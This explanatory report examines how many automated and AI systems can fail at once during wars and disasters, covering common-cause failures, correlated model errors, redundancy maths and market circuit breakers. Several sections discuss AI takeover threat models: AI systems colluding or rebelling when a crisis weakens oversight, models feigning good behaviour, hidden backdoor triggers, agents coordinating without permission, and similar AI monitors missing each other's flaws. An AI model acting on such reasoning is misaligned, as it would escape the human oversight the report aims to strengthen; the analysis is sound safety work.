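# Safeguards against the simultaneous failure of automated systems in wars and disasters

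## Why many automated systems can fail together

Automated systems trade shares, route network traffic, help balance power grids, guard computers against intruders and, increasingly, write and run software with little human help. Engineers usually plan for such systems to break one at a time, so that a spare, a neighbouring system or a person can cover the gap. That plan fails in a simultaneous failure, when many automated systems stop or misbehave in the same short period, whatever the reason. The spare is down as well, and the people who would have stepped in are already busy with something else.

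Automated systems range from simple controllers to AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools, credentials or devices. Agents deserve special attention because companies build great numbers of them on a few underlying models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of how insurers might cover AI agents, estimates that three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) hold 80% of the market. A flaw accidentally introduced by one provider could quickly reach every application built on its models.

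### Christiano's scenario

*What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), an influential LessWrong post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes where such dependence could lead. It starts from the premise that developers make AI systems by searching through huge numbers of candidate policies and keeping the ones that score well. Some of those policies may aim to gain influence, and they would score well too, because performing well is a good way to get it. Such systems would be useful and look harmless for years. Occasionally one would fail badly and people would patch it. If people patched the small failures well enough, they might never see a medium-sized one that prompted a larger response.

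In Christiano's scenario, society comes to rely on automated systems so heavily that it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure". He expects the catastrophe to come during a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. A few automated systems go wrong in response to a local shock. Their errors make the disruption worse, which exposes more systems to conditions unlike any in their training, and those systems fail too. People who are frightened and no longer have their usual incentives also make mistakes. Christiano finds it hard to see how unaided humans could withstand this without a deliberate, large and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on brittle automated systems.

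Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, reread the post about a year after first commenting on it and found it very vague. He could not tell from the passage on cascading failures what the systems would be doing, or what separates a shock that society survives from one that it does not. It was also unclear to him whether AI would have to control armies or whether basic infrastructure would be enough. He came to think the scenario less likely. His criticism is fair, and the scenario is vague partly because it treats several mechanisms as one.

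### Four routes to the same result

Pulled apart, they look like this:

- A shared component breaks: one faulty update crashes every computer that installs it.
- Shared unfamiliar conditions mislead many systems: a panic fills the news with one false story, and every trading agent that reads it sells.
- A cascade spreads: one network drops out, its traffic lands on the next, and that one drops out too.
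- AI systems stop cooperating: each of them judges that a war has left people too distracted to stop it.

Shared components are the cause of simultaneous failure with the longest record. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail for the same reason, such as a software fault or a power loss. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) acknowledges that a configuration update the security company released on 19 July 2024 crashed Windows computers running its software. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines. The effects were still broad because the customers were large organisations that other people depend on, so the number of machines affected is a poor measure of this kind of exposure.

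War can disable a shared component, just as a bad update can. At the start of March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports direct hits on two sites in the Emirates and damage from a strike near a third in Bahrain. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region suffered outages together, according to Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. These services had little in common except their reliance on AWS. A foundation model, the general-purpose AI model underneath many different agents, can also be a shared component. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that a fault in a shared model reaches every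 agent that uses it at once, so adding more agents does not dilute the fault.

Systems can also fail together even when every component works, if they have learned to respond in similar ways and meet the same unusual input. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents built on the same or similar models share blind spots. The agents then agree, which looks like confirmation to an observer.

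Using systems from different suppliers may not prevent them from failing together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same 64 trading scenarios and measured how closely their trades moved together after accounting for the obvious reason to trade, the gap between the price and the true value. The remaining similarity was greater between more capable models, and whether a pair came from the same company made no significant difference. In a simulated market with ordinary commentary, AI traders pulled prices towards the true value. In other runs, every trader received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30% too high. When all the traders in these runs were AI agents, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline, and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in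 the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% with neutral commentary.

This evidence comes from a simulation with one asset, and the experimenters built in the shared falsehood. It shows how such agents behave once they all believe the same wrong thing, but very little about how often that will happen outside the simulation. Still, it supports treating similar behaviour and concentrated supply as two problems, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) does in its list of systemic risks. A bank that signs up a second model provider has protected itself against an outage at the first, but it may have much less protection against both models making the same mistake about a war.

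A cascade is a failure that spreads because one system's bad output or absence makes the next one fail. OpenAI (2026) documents an example, an outage on 23 July 2026. An infrastructure provider's maintenance system extended a routine job to network devices outside its intended scope and removed routes that carried traffic in and out of a region. At 7:44 a.m. Pacific time, users began to see errors in ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the interface through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models. Engineers began moving traffic elsewhere at about 8:49, and service had started to recover by 11:16. Then the provider's automated protection against denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a service) switched on across further regions and dropped traffic there. Service did not fully recover until about 2:26 p.m. OpenAI mentions no attack, so the second wave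 of failures looks like the result of a false trip, in which a safeguard acts when nothing is wrong, either by error or because someone provoked it.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell how simultaneous failures were connected, or whether they were connected at all. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports the companies' explanations: a routing error at OpenAI, an infrastructure problem at Anthropic, and an outage at a Memphis computing centre run by SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. A shared component is a reasonable guess for Claude and Grok, since ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* notes that Anthropic had agreed to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. ITPro also reports a theory from users that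 people locked out of Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it, which would make the failure a cascade. OpenAI's explanation does not fit that theory very well. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* leaves the question of a common cause open, and coincidence remains possible.

The last possible cause is AI systems exploiting a crisis for their own ends. Nobody has observed this in a war or a disaster, so the case for it rests on argument. However, Redwood Research has described OpenAI agents in separate training and testing runs coordinating for weeks without permission.

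### Would AI systems use a crisis?

In the comments under paulfchristiano's post, Ngo originally objected that the systems with the most influence have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should have an incentive to police each other and to strengthen whatever prevents one. By comparison, he said, perhaps the world could not recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that does not make such coups likely unless the leaders have strong ways to coordinate and to bind themselves to deals that still hold afterwards.

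Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that a catastrophe might be a faster or surer way for an AI system to gain influence than continuing to follow the rules. The system might predict that people would otherwise organise and take back what they had lost, or it might expect to seize resources in the confusion. People might also voluntarily give it more power, hoping it would help with the disaster. This last possibility is worrying even without a plot, because emergencies tempt officials to widen an AI system's permissions. Wei Dai also doubted that strong coordination was necessary, since many military commanders in China's Warlord Era went their own way without it. In Wei Dai's view, the main reason today's leaders don't do the same is that most of them see nothing to gain.

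Ngo answered that it depends on whether the systems able to cause a catastrophe, and to profit from it, could coordinate while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country. He was unsure whether AI systems would become that powerful, and he mainly doubted that things would go wrong in this particular way.

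In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) describes two equilibria, situations in which no single system gains by changing course alone. In one, every AI system behaves because it expects the others to help suppress any that rebels. In the other, no system is deterred from rebelling because each expects the rest to join in. Human revolts and coups have the same structure. A hot war could shift the world from the first equilibrium to the second because it makes problems harder for people to detect, provides cover for odd behaviour and hinders any response. Each system that rebels then makes rebellion more attractive to the others.

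This answers a good part of Ngo's objection. Systems with much to lose have reason to keep order only while they expect it to last, and a war is a public signal that it may not. But the argument cannot establish that training produces systems with such aims. Christiano called his conclusions speculative, plausible at the level of tens of percent, and thought that people would probably have been all right if every deep-learning system of that time had turned hostile at once. His tone had changed by November 2026, when he described the risk of an AI takeover within three years as "high" in a lecture (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). A takeover here means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control and people can no longer stop them. He added that no such estimate is based on a quantitative model.

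If he is right about the two equilibria, safeguards have some of their effect before anyone uses them. A dependable way to halt AI systems makes defection less likely to be worthwhile, provided the systems can tell that the method is dependable.

### Five safeguards on one timeline

An emergency of this kind has six stages: normal running, shock, detection, halt, manual operation, and restart. In real events the stages overlap, and an emergency sometimes returns to an earlier one, but the order helps show where each safeguard belongs.

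During normal running, operators build an out-of-band channel, a monitoring or command link that does not depend on the network or system it watches, so that they can still monitor the system and give orders if it fails. When the shock comes, a system that loses power, contact or authority automatically enters its fail-safe default, the state its designers chose because it does the least harm. Detection relies on a tripwire, a monitored signal whose appearance triggers a fixed response, here a cut in an AI system's permissions. The halt comes from a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically slows or stops activity across a system when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold. Manual fallback then takes over, meaning the people, skills, equipment and procedures that can run a function without the automated system. Restart has no safeguard of its own, even though the second wave of the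 July outage began after service had started to come back.

Safeguards have to work in a war or disaster, when conditions differ from those in which people designed and tested them. Engineers set thresholds and tune detectors on ordinary traffic, but in a war even legitimate activity becomes unusual, as customers empty their accounts and networks reroute around damage. A detector tuned to peacetime will flag some of this activity. Operators who respond by making the detector less sensitive may then miss a real fault.

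Communication links can also fail, and an order to stop an automated system has to travel over them. Kahn reports that seventeen submarine cables run through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. In March 2026, both the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz, another choke point for data, were in active conflict zones. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London who had discussed such choke points with senior officials around the world, told Kahn that "basically no one is thinking about these risks in a systematic way."

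When many automated systems fail together, skilled people run short because everyone needs the same ones at once. After the faulty CrowdStrike update, Microsoft published instructions for repairing machines by hand and had its own staff working around the clock, even though it was peacetime and roads and telephones were working. More automation may further reduce the number of people able to step in. In a future that Christiano sketched in 2023, AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, and few people understand the domains they would have to take over.

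Operators are also under pressure to leave automated systems running. According to news reports cited by Kahn, the US military used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence assessments and target identification during its strikes on Iran. An officer who suspects a fault in the model must weigh it against the harm of losing the model mid-operation. Banks and hospitals face a milder version of the same choice, and the longer they delay, the more time a cascading failure has to spread.

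A system that stops in time may still take a long time to restart. After the Gulf strikes, Bloomberg reported, AWS told its customers to expect a "prolonged" recovery because the damage was physical. Rebuilding a burnt-out building takes longer than rolling back a bad update.

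## How shared causes defeat redundancy

The usual protection against a machine breaking down is a second machine. A spare pump, computer or monitor is worth its cost because it and the original should rarely fail at the same time. The chance that both fail together depends on what they have in common, and nuclear engineers estimate it with a simple model.

### The beta-factor model

A redundant system might have two identical channels, each able to do the whole job alone, such as two devices that can each cut an AI agent off from a bank's payment network. If each channel fails one in every hundred times it is needed, its probability of failure on demand, q, is 0.01. If the failures are independent, meaning that one channel's failure doesn't change the other's chance of failing, both fail with probability q² = 0.0001.

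The beta-factor model divides each channel's failures into two groups. A fraction β (beta) comes from common causes, such as a flood, a bug in software that both channels run, or a technician who sets both wrongly on the same afternoon. The remaining faults are private to one channel and independent. The model is all-or-nothing: as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, a common cause takes out every component in the group. The probability that both channels fail is therefore

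βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With β = 0.1, this comes to 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108, roughly eleven times the figure for independent channels. Common causes account for more than 90% of the total.

| Identical channels | All fail, β = 0 | All fail, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |

Adding a third channel makes total failure only about 7% less likely, whereas it would make it a hundred times less likely if the channels failed independently. No number of further channels can reduce the probability below βq, which is 0.001. Halving β helps far more, lowering the probability for two channels to about 0.0006. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 was close to a case of β = 1, because a spare computer that had installed it crashed along with the main one.

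Analysts of American nuclear plants now mostly use more detailed versions of the model. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that replaces β with a set of alpha factors. Each alpha factor is the share of failure events that disable a particular number of components in a group, such as exactly two or exactly three. Analysts estimate these shares by counting events in a national database. Software designers have no such database, so for a long time they assumed that programs written by different people would fail at different times.

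### Programs written separately

N-version programming rests on this assumption. Several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption directly. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, then ran on a million more, with a trusted 28th program supplying the correct outputs.

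Of the 27 versions, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. Yet at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. Working at the same university could not explain these joint failures, because versions from both universities had the common faults.

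Many of the common faults were mistakes in geometry or numerical analysis. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles would give the same result as comparing the angles, but rounding can make the results differ in borderline cases. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. Keeping the programmers apart did little to prevent these mistakes, because the same parts of the problem were hard for all of them.

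Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. One complaint was that the programmers were students, not professionals. Bishop (1995) makes a more technical objection in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, which is that the anti-missile program combines many conditions with a logical OR, which gives "true" if any input is true. A wrong input therefore stays hidden until all the others are false. The test data determine when that happens, so unrelated errors in different programs show up on the same tests. Bishop thinks this makes the program something of a worst case.

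In a NASA experiment that Bishop reviews, voting among three versions cut the average failure rate only fourfold. A later flight-control project, with better handling of the specification and much tougher acceptance tests, cut it by a factor of about 13. Knight and Leveson concluded that separate versions may still help, but less than they would if they failed independently, and that leaving their diversity to chance may not be enough.

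Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake, which appeared in all three languages, was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

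Voting still helped. Across every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. Within each language, programs also failed together on exactly 419 inputs, so voting seems to have removed the errors specific to individual programs but left one shared mistake, much as adding channels cannot reduce the probability of failure below βq.

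In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested voting among five AI-written programs on 224 programming problems. Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the figure dropped below 30%. Varying the model helped much more than varying the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

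### How often AI models make the same mistake

In a crisis, AI models may themselves be the redundant channels, for instance when one model checks another's decisions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 models gave the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. On a second set, which offered more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those with different developers and architectures. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

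Part of this overlap comes from the questions. Some have one especially tempting wrong answer, and if an answer key contains an error, all the good models will appear to share a mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by comparing each pair's shared errors with how often other models agree on the same question. That is the right correction for studying how similar two models are, but it makes little difference to someone relying on both as monitors, because a trick that fools both will get past them whether or not their similarity is the reason.

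Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined what similarity does to supervision. Raw agreement is a poor measure of it, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that could remain:

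similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They also had nine models grade other models' answers, and every judge gave higher marks to models similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for the graded models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that this happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

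Adding more models does not necessarily prevent simultaneous failure. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted that all 67 would fail together on only 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%, but the gap illustrates that pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models fail together, which is the rate that matters for a safeguard.

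*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it because, on average, 87% of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option.

Some pairs of models do seem to make different errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models' errors across 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, against an average of 0.90 among a group of weaker models. The test was small, and its result appears to conflict with the finding that better models err more alike. Still, it suggests that a buyer who wants a second opinion should measure how similar the errors of a particular pair are, and measure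 again when either model changes.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models are independent. They may have learned from the same public text, descend from the same base model, or run inside the same software with the same instructions. To test whether an AI system is independent of another whose work it checks, Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which the checker misses the other system's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws planted independently. A ratio of one indicates independence, and a higher ratio means that the checker is especially likely to miss the other system's flaws.

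### Layers of AI safety

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to the techniques that developers use to make AI systems safe. Developers often speak of defence in depth, which means combining several imperfect protections. If ten techniques each failed with probability 0.1 and were independent, they would all fail together once in ten billion times. If they were perfectly correlated, that probability would be 0.1, the same as for a single technique. Under the beta-factor model, if only one failure in a hundred has a common cause, all ten fail together about once in a thousand times.

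Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, including sudden jumps in capability, AI systems that feign good behaviour, and AI systems that collude. Training a model on people's ratings, training it on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one all fit easily into current practice, but they have almost the same weaknesses. Five of the seven conditions could defeat all three. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, which reads and adjusts a model's internal activity, have nearly complementary weaknesses. Dung and Mai would like more research on combining these two.

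The arithmetic is sound, but the comparison is much less certain. It rests on judgement, as Dung and Mai admit, and their summary table does not always match their discussion. For example, the table lists iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into pieces for weaker AI systems, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but in the discussion they write that both might affect it.

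Techniques that share a weakness also don't necessarily fail together. Dung and Mai count a condition against a technique if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure. When models are deceptive, two techniques might each have a 10% chance of failing but fail independently of each other, so using both would add substantial protection. Only experiments can settle how often they fail together. Dung and Mai cite one by Hubinger and colleagues, in which several standard training methods combined could not remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. This supports their concern, but it covers only one kind of failure.

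They also deliberately leave out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls, so their argument does not show that an external device that cuts an AI system's permissions shares the weaknesses of the system's training. It does give a reason not to count an AI monitor as a separate layer if its developer trained it the same way as the agent it watches.

### What a crisis does to β

β depends on conditions, although the discussion so far has treated it as fixed. Ma and colleagues sort nuclear equipment failures by cause. Their initial estimates of the share of failures that disable several components are two to three times higher for environmental causes (fire, smoke, impacts, extreme temperatures, natural events) than for all causes together. In one category of motor-driven pump failures, the share that disabled two pumps was 1.1% overall and 3.5% for environmental causes. The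 estimates pool rather different kinds of equipment and come from peacetime plants, so they suggest the direction of the effect in a war but not its size.

Components can fail together even if they share no parts. Drawing on work by Eckhardt and Lee, Ghanem writes the probability of a joint failure as the product of the two average failure rates plus their covariance, which measures how much the two rates rise and fall together. A crisis makes the covariance large because it strains every component at once.

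Suppose two channels from different suppliers each fail on 1% of demands overall. One demand in a hundred comes during a crisis, when each channel fails half the time. On the other 99, each fails about 0.5% of the time. Even if the channels fail independently within each kind of situation, both fail on about 0.25% of all demands, which is 25 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their average failure rates. During a crisis, both fail one time in four. That is the relevant rate for a safeguard meant to work in a crisis, and it can't be seen in records from quiet years, even long ones.

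There is little data for estimating such numbers, and new data is arriving more slowly. The database that Ma and colleagues use recorded about 33 common-cause events a year in 1997–2001 and about three a year in 2017–2020. This decline is good for the plants but leaves fewer events to learn from. Testing cannot make up for the missing data when software must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

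### Misbehaviour that waits for its moment

The beta-factor model assumes that failures are accidents that occur at some rate. This assumption does not hold for an AI system that behaves well until a war gives misbehaviour a good chance of success, as in Christiano's scenario. Such a system's record contains no failures from which to estimate q or β, and the emergency that makes the safeguard necessary also triggers the misbehaviour.

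Models from different companies could make quite different errors in peacetime and still collude in a crisis if collusion served each model's goals. Benchmarks that measure how often models give the same wrong answers cannot rule this out, so a low correlation between two models' ordinary mistakes offers little reassurance.

Human attackers cause a similar problem because they choose their inputs. The worst group of three programs in the experiment by Ron and colleagues failed on 419 of a million random inputs, or 0.04%. Someone who knew about the mistake with the circles could make that group fail every time.

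In these cases, it is more useful to ask what an attacker or a misbehaving AI system would have to control to defeat every channel. Two monitors from different suppliers that share an administrator password give no more protection than one against anyone who has that password. A switch that the AI system cannot reach counts as a separate obstacle, even though nobody can estimate how likely it is to fail.

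### What still helps, and what it costs

Using separate suppliers still helps against one company's outage or bad update, but it helps less if both suppliers rent the same data centre. Physical separation helps against fire, flood and bombing if the sites are too far apart for a single event to hit them all. The Gulf attacks, for example, extended across two countries.

Simple devices without AI are probably the most valuable addition, because they are a different kind of system from the ones they guard. Ghanem argues that fixed-rule checking tools and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the classes of fault they cover. Bishop describes the same principle in Canada's CANDU reactors, where two different computer systems each trigger a separate shutdown mechanism without waiting for a vote. For AI agents, an equivalent might be a device that blocks payments above a fixed daily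 total. It would work whichever model ran the agent, and a false news story could not change the limit. Harmful payments that kept the total under the limit would still go through.

Safety also depends on how designers combine channels. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. Such a pair is dangerous only if both programs are wrong. Bishop calculates that if each program has a 90% chance of being free of faults, a pair that stops on disagreement has a 99% chance of being safe, compared with 97% for three programs that vote. However, the pair causes more unnecessary stops, since a fault in either program can stop the trains. The method also suits only systems for which stopping is safe.

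Building diverse versions of a system is expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the cost of N independent versions at around N times the cost of one, although language models have made each version much cheaper to write. Running the versions together brings further difficulties. Designers must stop correct programs from working against each other. Bishop gives the example of two trains approaching a junction, where holding either train is safe but the programs must agree on which one to hold. Using two systems also requires staff who understand both.

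Bishop warns that diverse software may conform very reliably to the wrong specification, and would often rather spend the effort on a protective system that works differently.

Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, note that redundant AI systems need extra computing, energy and infrastructure. They suggest increasing redundancy when risk is high and reducing it when risk or the energy supply is low. That is sensible in ordinary times, but a war can raise the risk and cut the power on the same day. Operators who adopt the idea would have to decide beforehand which condition takes priority, and keep enough fuel in reserve to carry out that decision.

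## Circuit breakers that halt activity at a threshold

A circuit breaker can stop a system before anyone understands what is wrong with it, but only if the problem changes the quantity the breaker measures.

Designers of a circuit breaker have to choose what to measure, what threshold to set, how much activity to halt, how long to halt it, and what must happen before it resumes. A household breaker measures electric current, might have a threshold of 16 amps, and cuts off one circuit until somebody resets the switch by hand.

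Programmers borrowed the idea to keep one failing service from dragging down the services that call it. Suppose an online shop's checkout program relies on a payment service, and the payment service slows down. Each checkout waits, gives up and tries again, so the payment service receives more traffic just when it can handle less. A software circuit breaker in the checkout program counts the failed calls and moves between three states:

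- Closed: calls go through as usual. (The name comes from wiring, where current flows in a closed circuit.) If, say, half of the last 20 calls fail, the breaker opens.
- Open: for perhaps 30 seconds, the program refuses every call immediately, without contacting the payment service.
- Half-open: the program lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed, the breaker closes again. If they fail, it opens for another 30 seconds.

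In the half-open state, a program resumes normal calls only after trial calls show that the payment service has recovered. This works less well when thousands of programs opened their breakers at the same moment, because their trial calls also arrive together. Programmers therefore add random delays. Without them, a restart can cause a new overload, as one did at Google Cloud in 2025.

### The rules in US stock markets

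Stock exchanges have the best-documented circuit breakers, with public rules and records precise to the second. In the United States, one set of rules covers the whole market and another covers individual stocks. The market-wide rules use the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies.

| Rule | Measured quantity | Threshold | What stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | 7% | The whole market | 15 minutes |
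| Level 2 | The same | 13% | The whole market | 15 minutes |
| Level 3 | The same | 20% | The whole market | Rest of the day |
| Limit up-limit down | One stock's price against its average over the past five minutes | 5% for most large stocks | That stock | 5 minutes |

Levels 1 and 2 apply only before 3:25 p.m., while Level 3 applies all day. The single-stock rule forbids trades outside a band around the recent average price. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses. Smaller and cheaper stocks have wider bands, and many stocks' bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

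According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, the market-wide thresholds were 10%, 20% and 30% until 2013. They applied to the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of only 30 companies.

### Five seconds in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling when one firm began an automated sale of about $4 billion of E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 and trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The firm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Other investors were selling as well. Within four and a half minutes the E-mini lost 5%, and standing orders to buy the largest S&P 500 fund fell to a quarter of their morning level. According to TD Ameritrade (2020), the Dow fell 9% in about ten minutes.

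At 2:45:28, a CME safeguard called Stop Logic halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and each such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next order. Stop Logic pauses trading only when this chain would carry the price outside a set range. Drum (2010) quotes the regulators' account that selling pressure partly eased during the pause and that prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33. In its slides, the SEC (2010) also dates the start of the rebound to the pause.

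Five seconds is too short for most people to reconsider anything, so the pause probably helped by interrupting programs that were reacting to one another's trades and letting orders from new buyers accumulate. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee later concluded that the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. Bad news gives traders a real reason to want a lower price, which a pause can't remove.

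The halt also covered only the futures. As E-mini prices steadied, a second shortage of buyers was developing in individual stocks, some of which briefly traded at a cent. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had its own safeguard that slowed trading in a falling stock to give buyers time to arrive, but other exchanges did not slow down with it. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes the regulators' preliminary hypothesis that this mismatch made the crash worse. When a stock trades on many exchanges, slowing it on one may send orders to the others instead of calming the market.

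The limit up-limit down rule came out of this episode, and its pauses apply on every US exchange and in off-exchange trading. CME now also halts a future and all its associated options together when the price moves too far within a set time, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*.

### A thousand halts in one morning

The new single-stock rule had its first severe test on 24 August 2015, when prices fell sharply at the opening of US markets after a sell-off in China. There were 1,278 trading halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in just 327 exchange-traded products, mostly exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares represent a basket of other investments. The market-wide breaker did not trip because the index never fell far enough.

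Safeguards at the opening seem to have caused some of the later halts. Traders work out what an ETF is worth from the prices of the stocks it holds. That morning, nearly half of the underlying securities did not start trading at the NYSE's opening because of measures meant to prevent a severe sell-off. Without those prices, it was harder to tell whether an ETF was underpriced or its holdings had lost value, and ETF prices fell far enough to trigger halts in ETF trading. This can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile even though every Nasdaq-listed stock opened on time, according to InvestmentNews.

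*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, by the SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016), examines what distinguished the funds that paused. It compares that morning's trading with the four previous Mondays. Funds in the top quarter for increases in trading volume were seven times more likely to pause than those in the bottom quarter. The ratio was five for drops in the number of standing orders. The strongest predictor was how closely a fund normally moved with the S&P 500, with the top quarter 21 times more likely to pause than the bottom quarter. A fund's size and usual volatility did not predict pauses.

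So the halts clustered in funds that investors could use to sell the whole market quickly. One shared cause had set off hundreds of separate breakers. Of the 231 funds that paused in Gerig and Murphy's main sample, 180 first paused in the opening 15 minutes, even though the price bands were then twice their normal width.

Reopening was also difficult. The affected products averaged more than three halts each, so trading often resumed only to stop again. Exchanges reopen a stock with an auction, which collects buy and sell orders and finds a price at which they match. Limits on how far that price could move sometimes kept it too far from what traders would accept. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports the SEC's preliminary finding that trading rules and opening procedures had added to the volatility. NYSE's proposed remedies included longer halts where buy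 and sell orders remained out of balance, and common reopening procedures across exchanges. Both would tie the end of a halt more closely to market conditions.

### China's breaker and the magnet effect

A breaker can also cause some of the selling it is meant to prevent. If traders expect a halt, those who want to sell have a reason to do so before it begins. Their selling brings the halt closer, which pushes others to sell sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect.

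In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the breaker's first day of operation, and again on 7 January, within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, saying it had not been the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good.

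The narrow gap between the thresholds made a rush to sell likely. Once the first halt ended, a further fall of two percentage points would prevent anyone from trading until the next day. In the American system, the first and second thresholds are six points apart, and even the second brings only a 15-minute halt.

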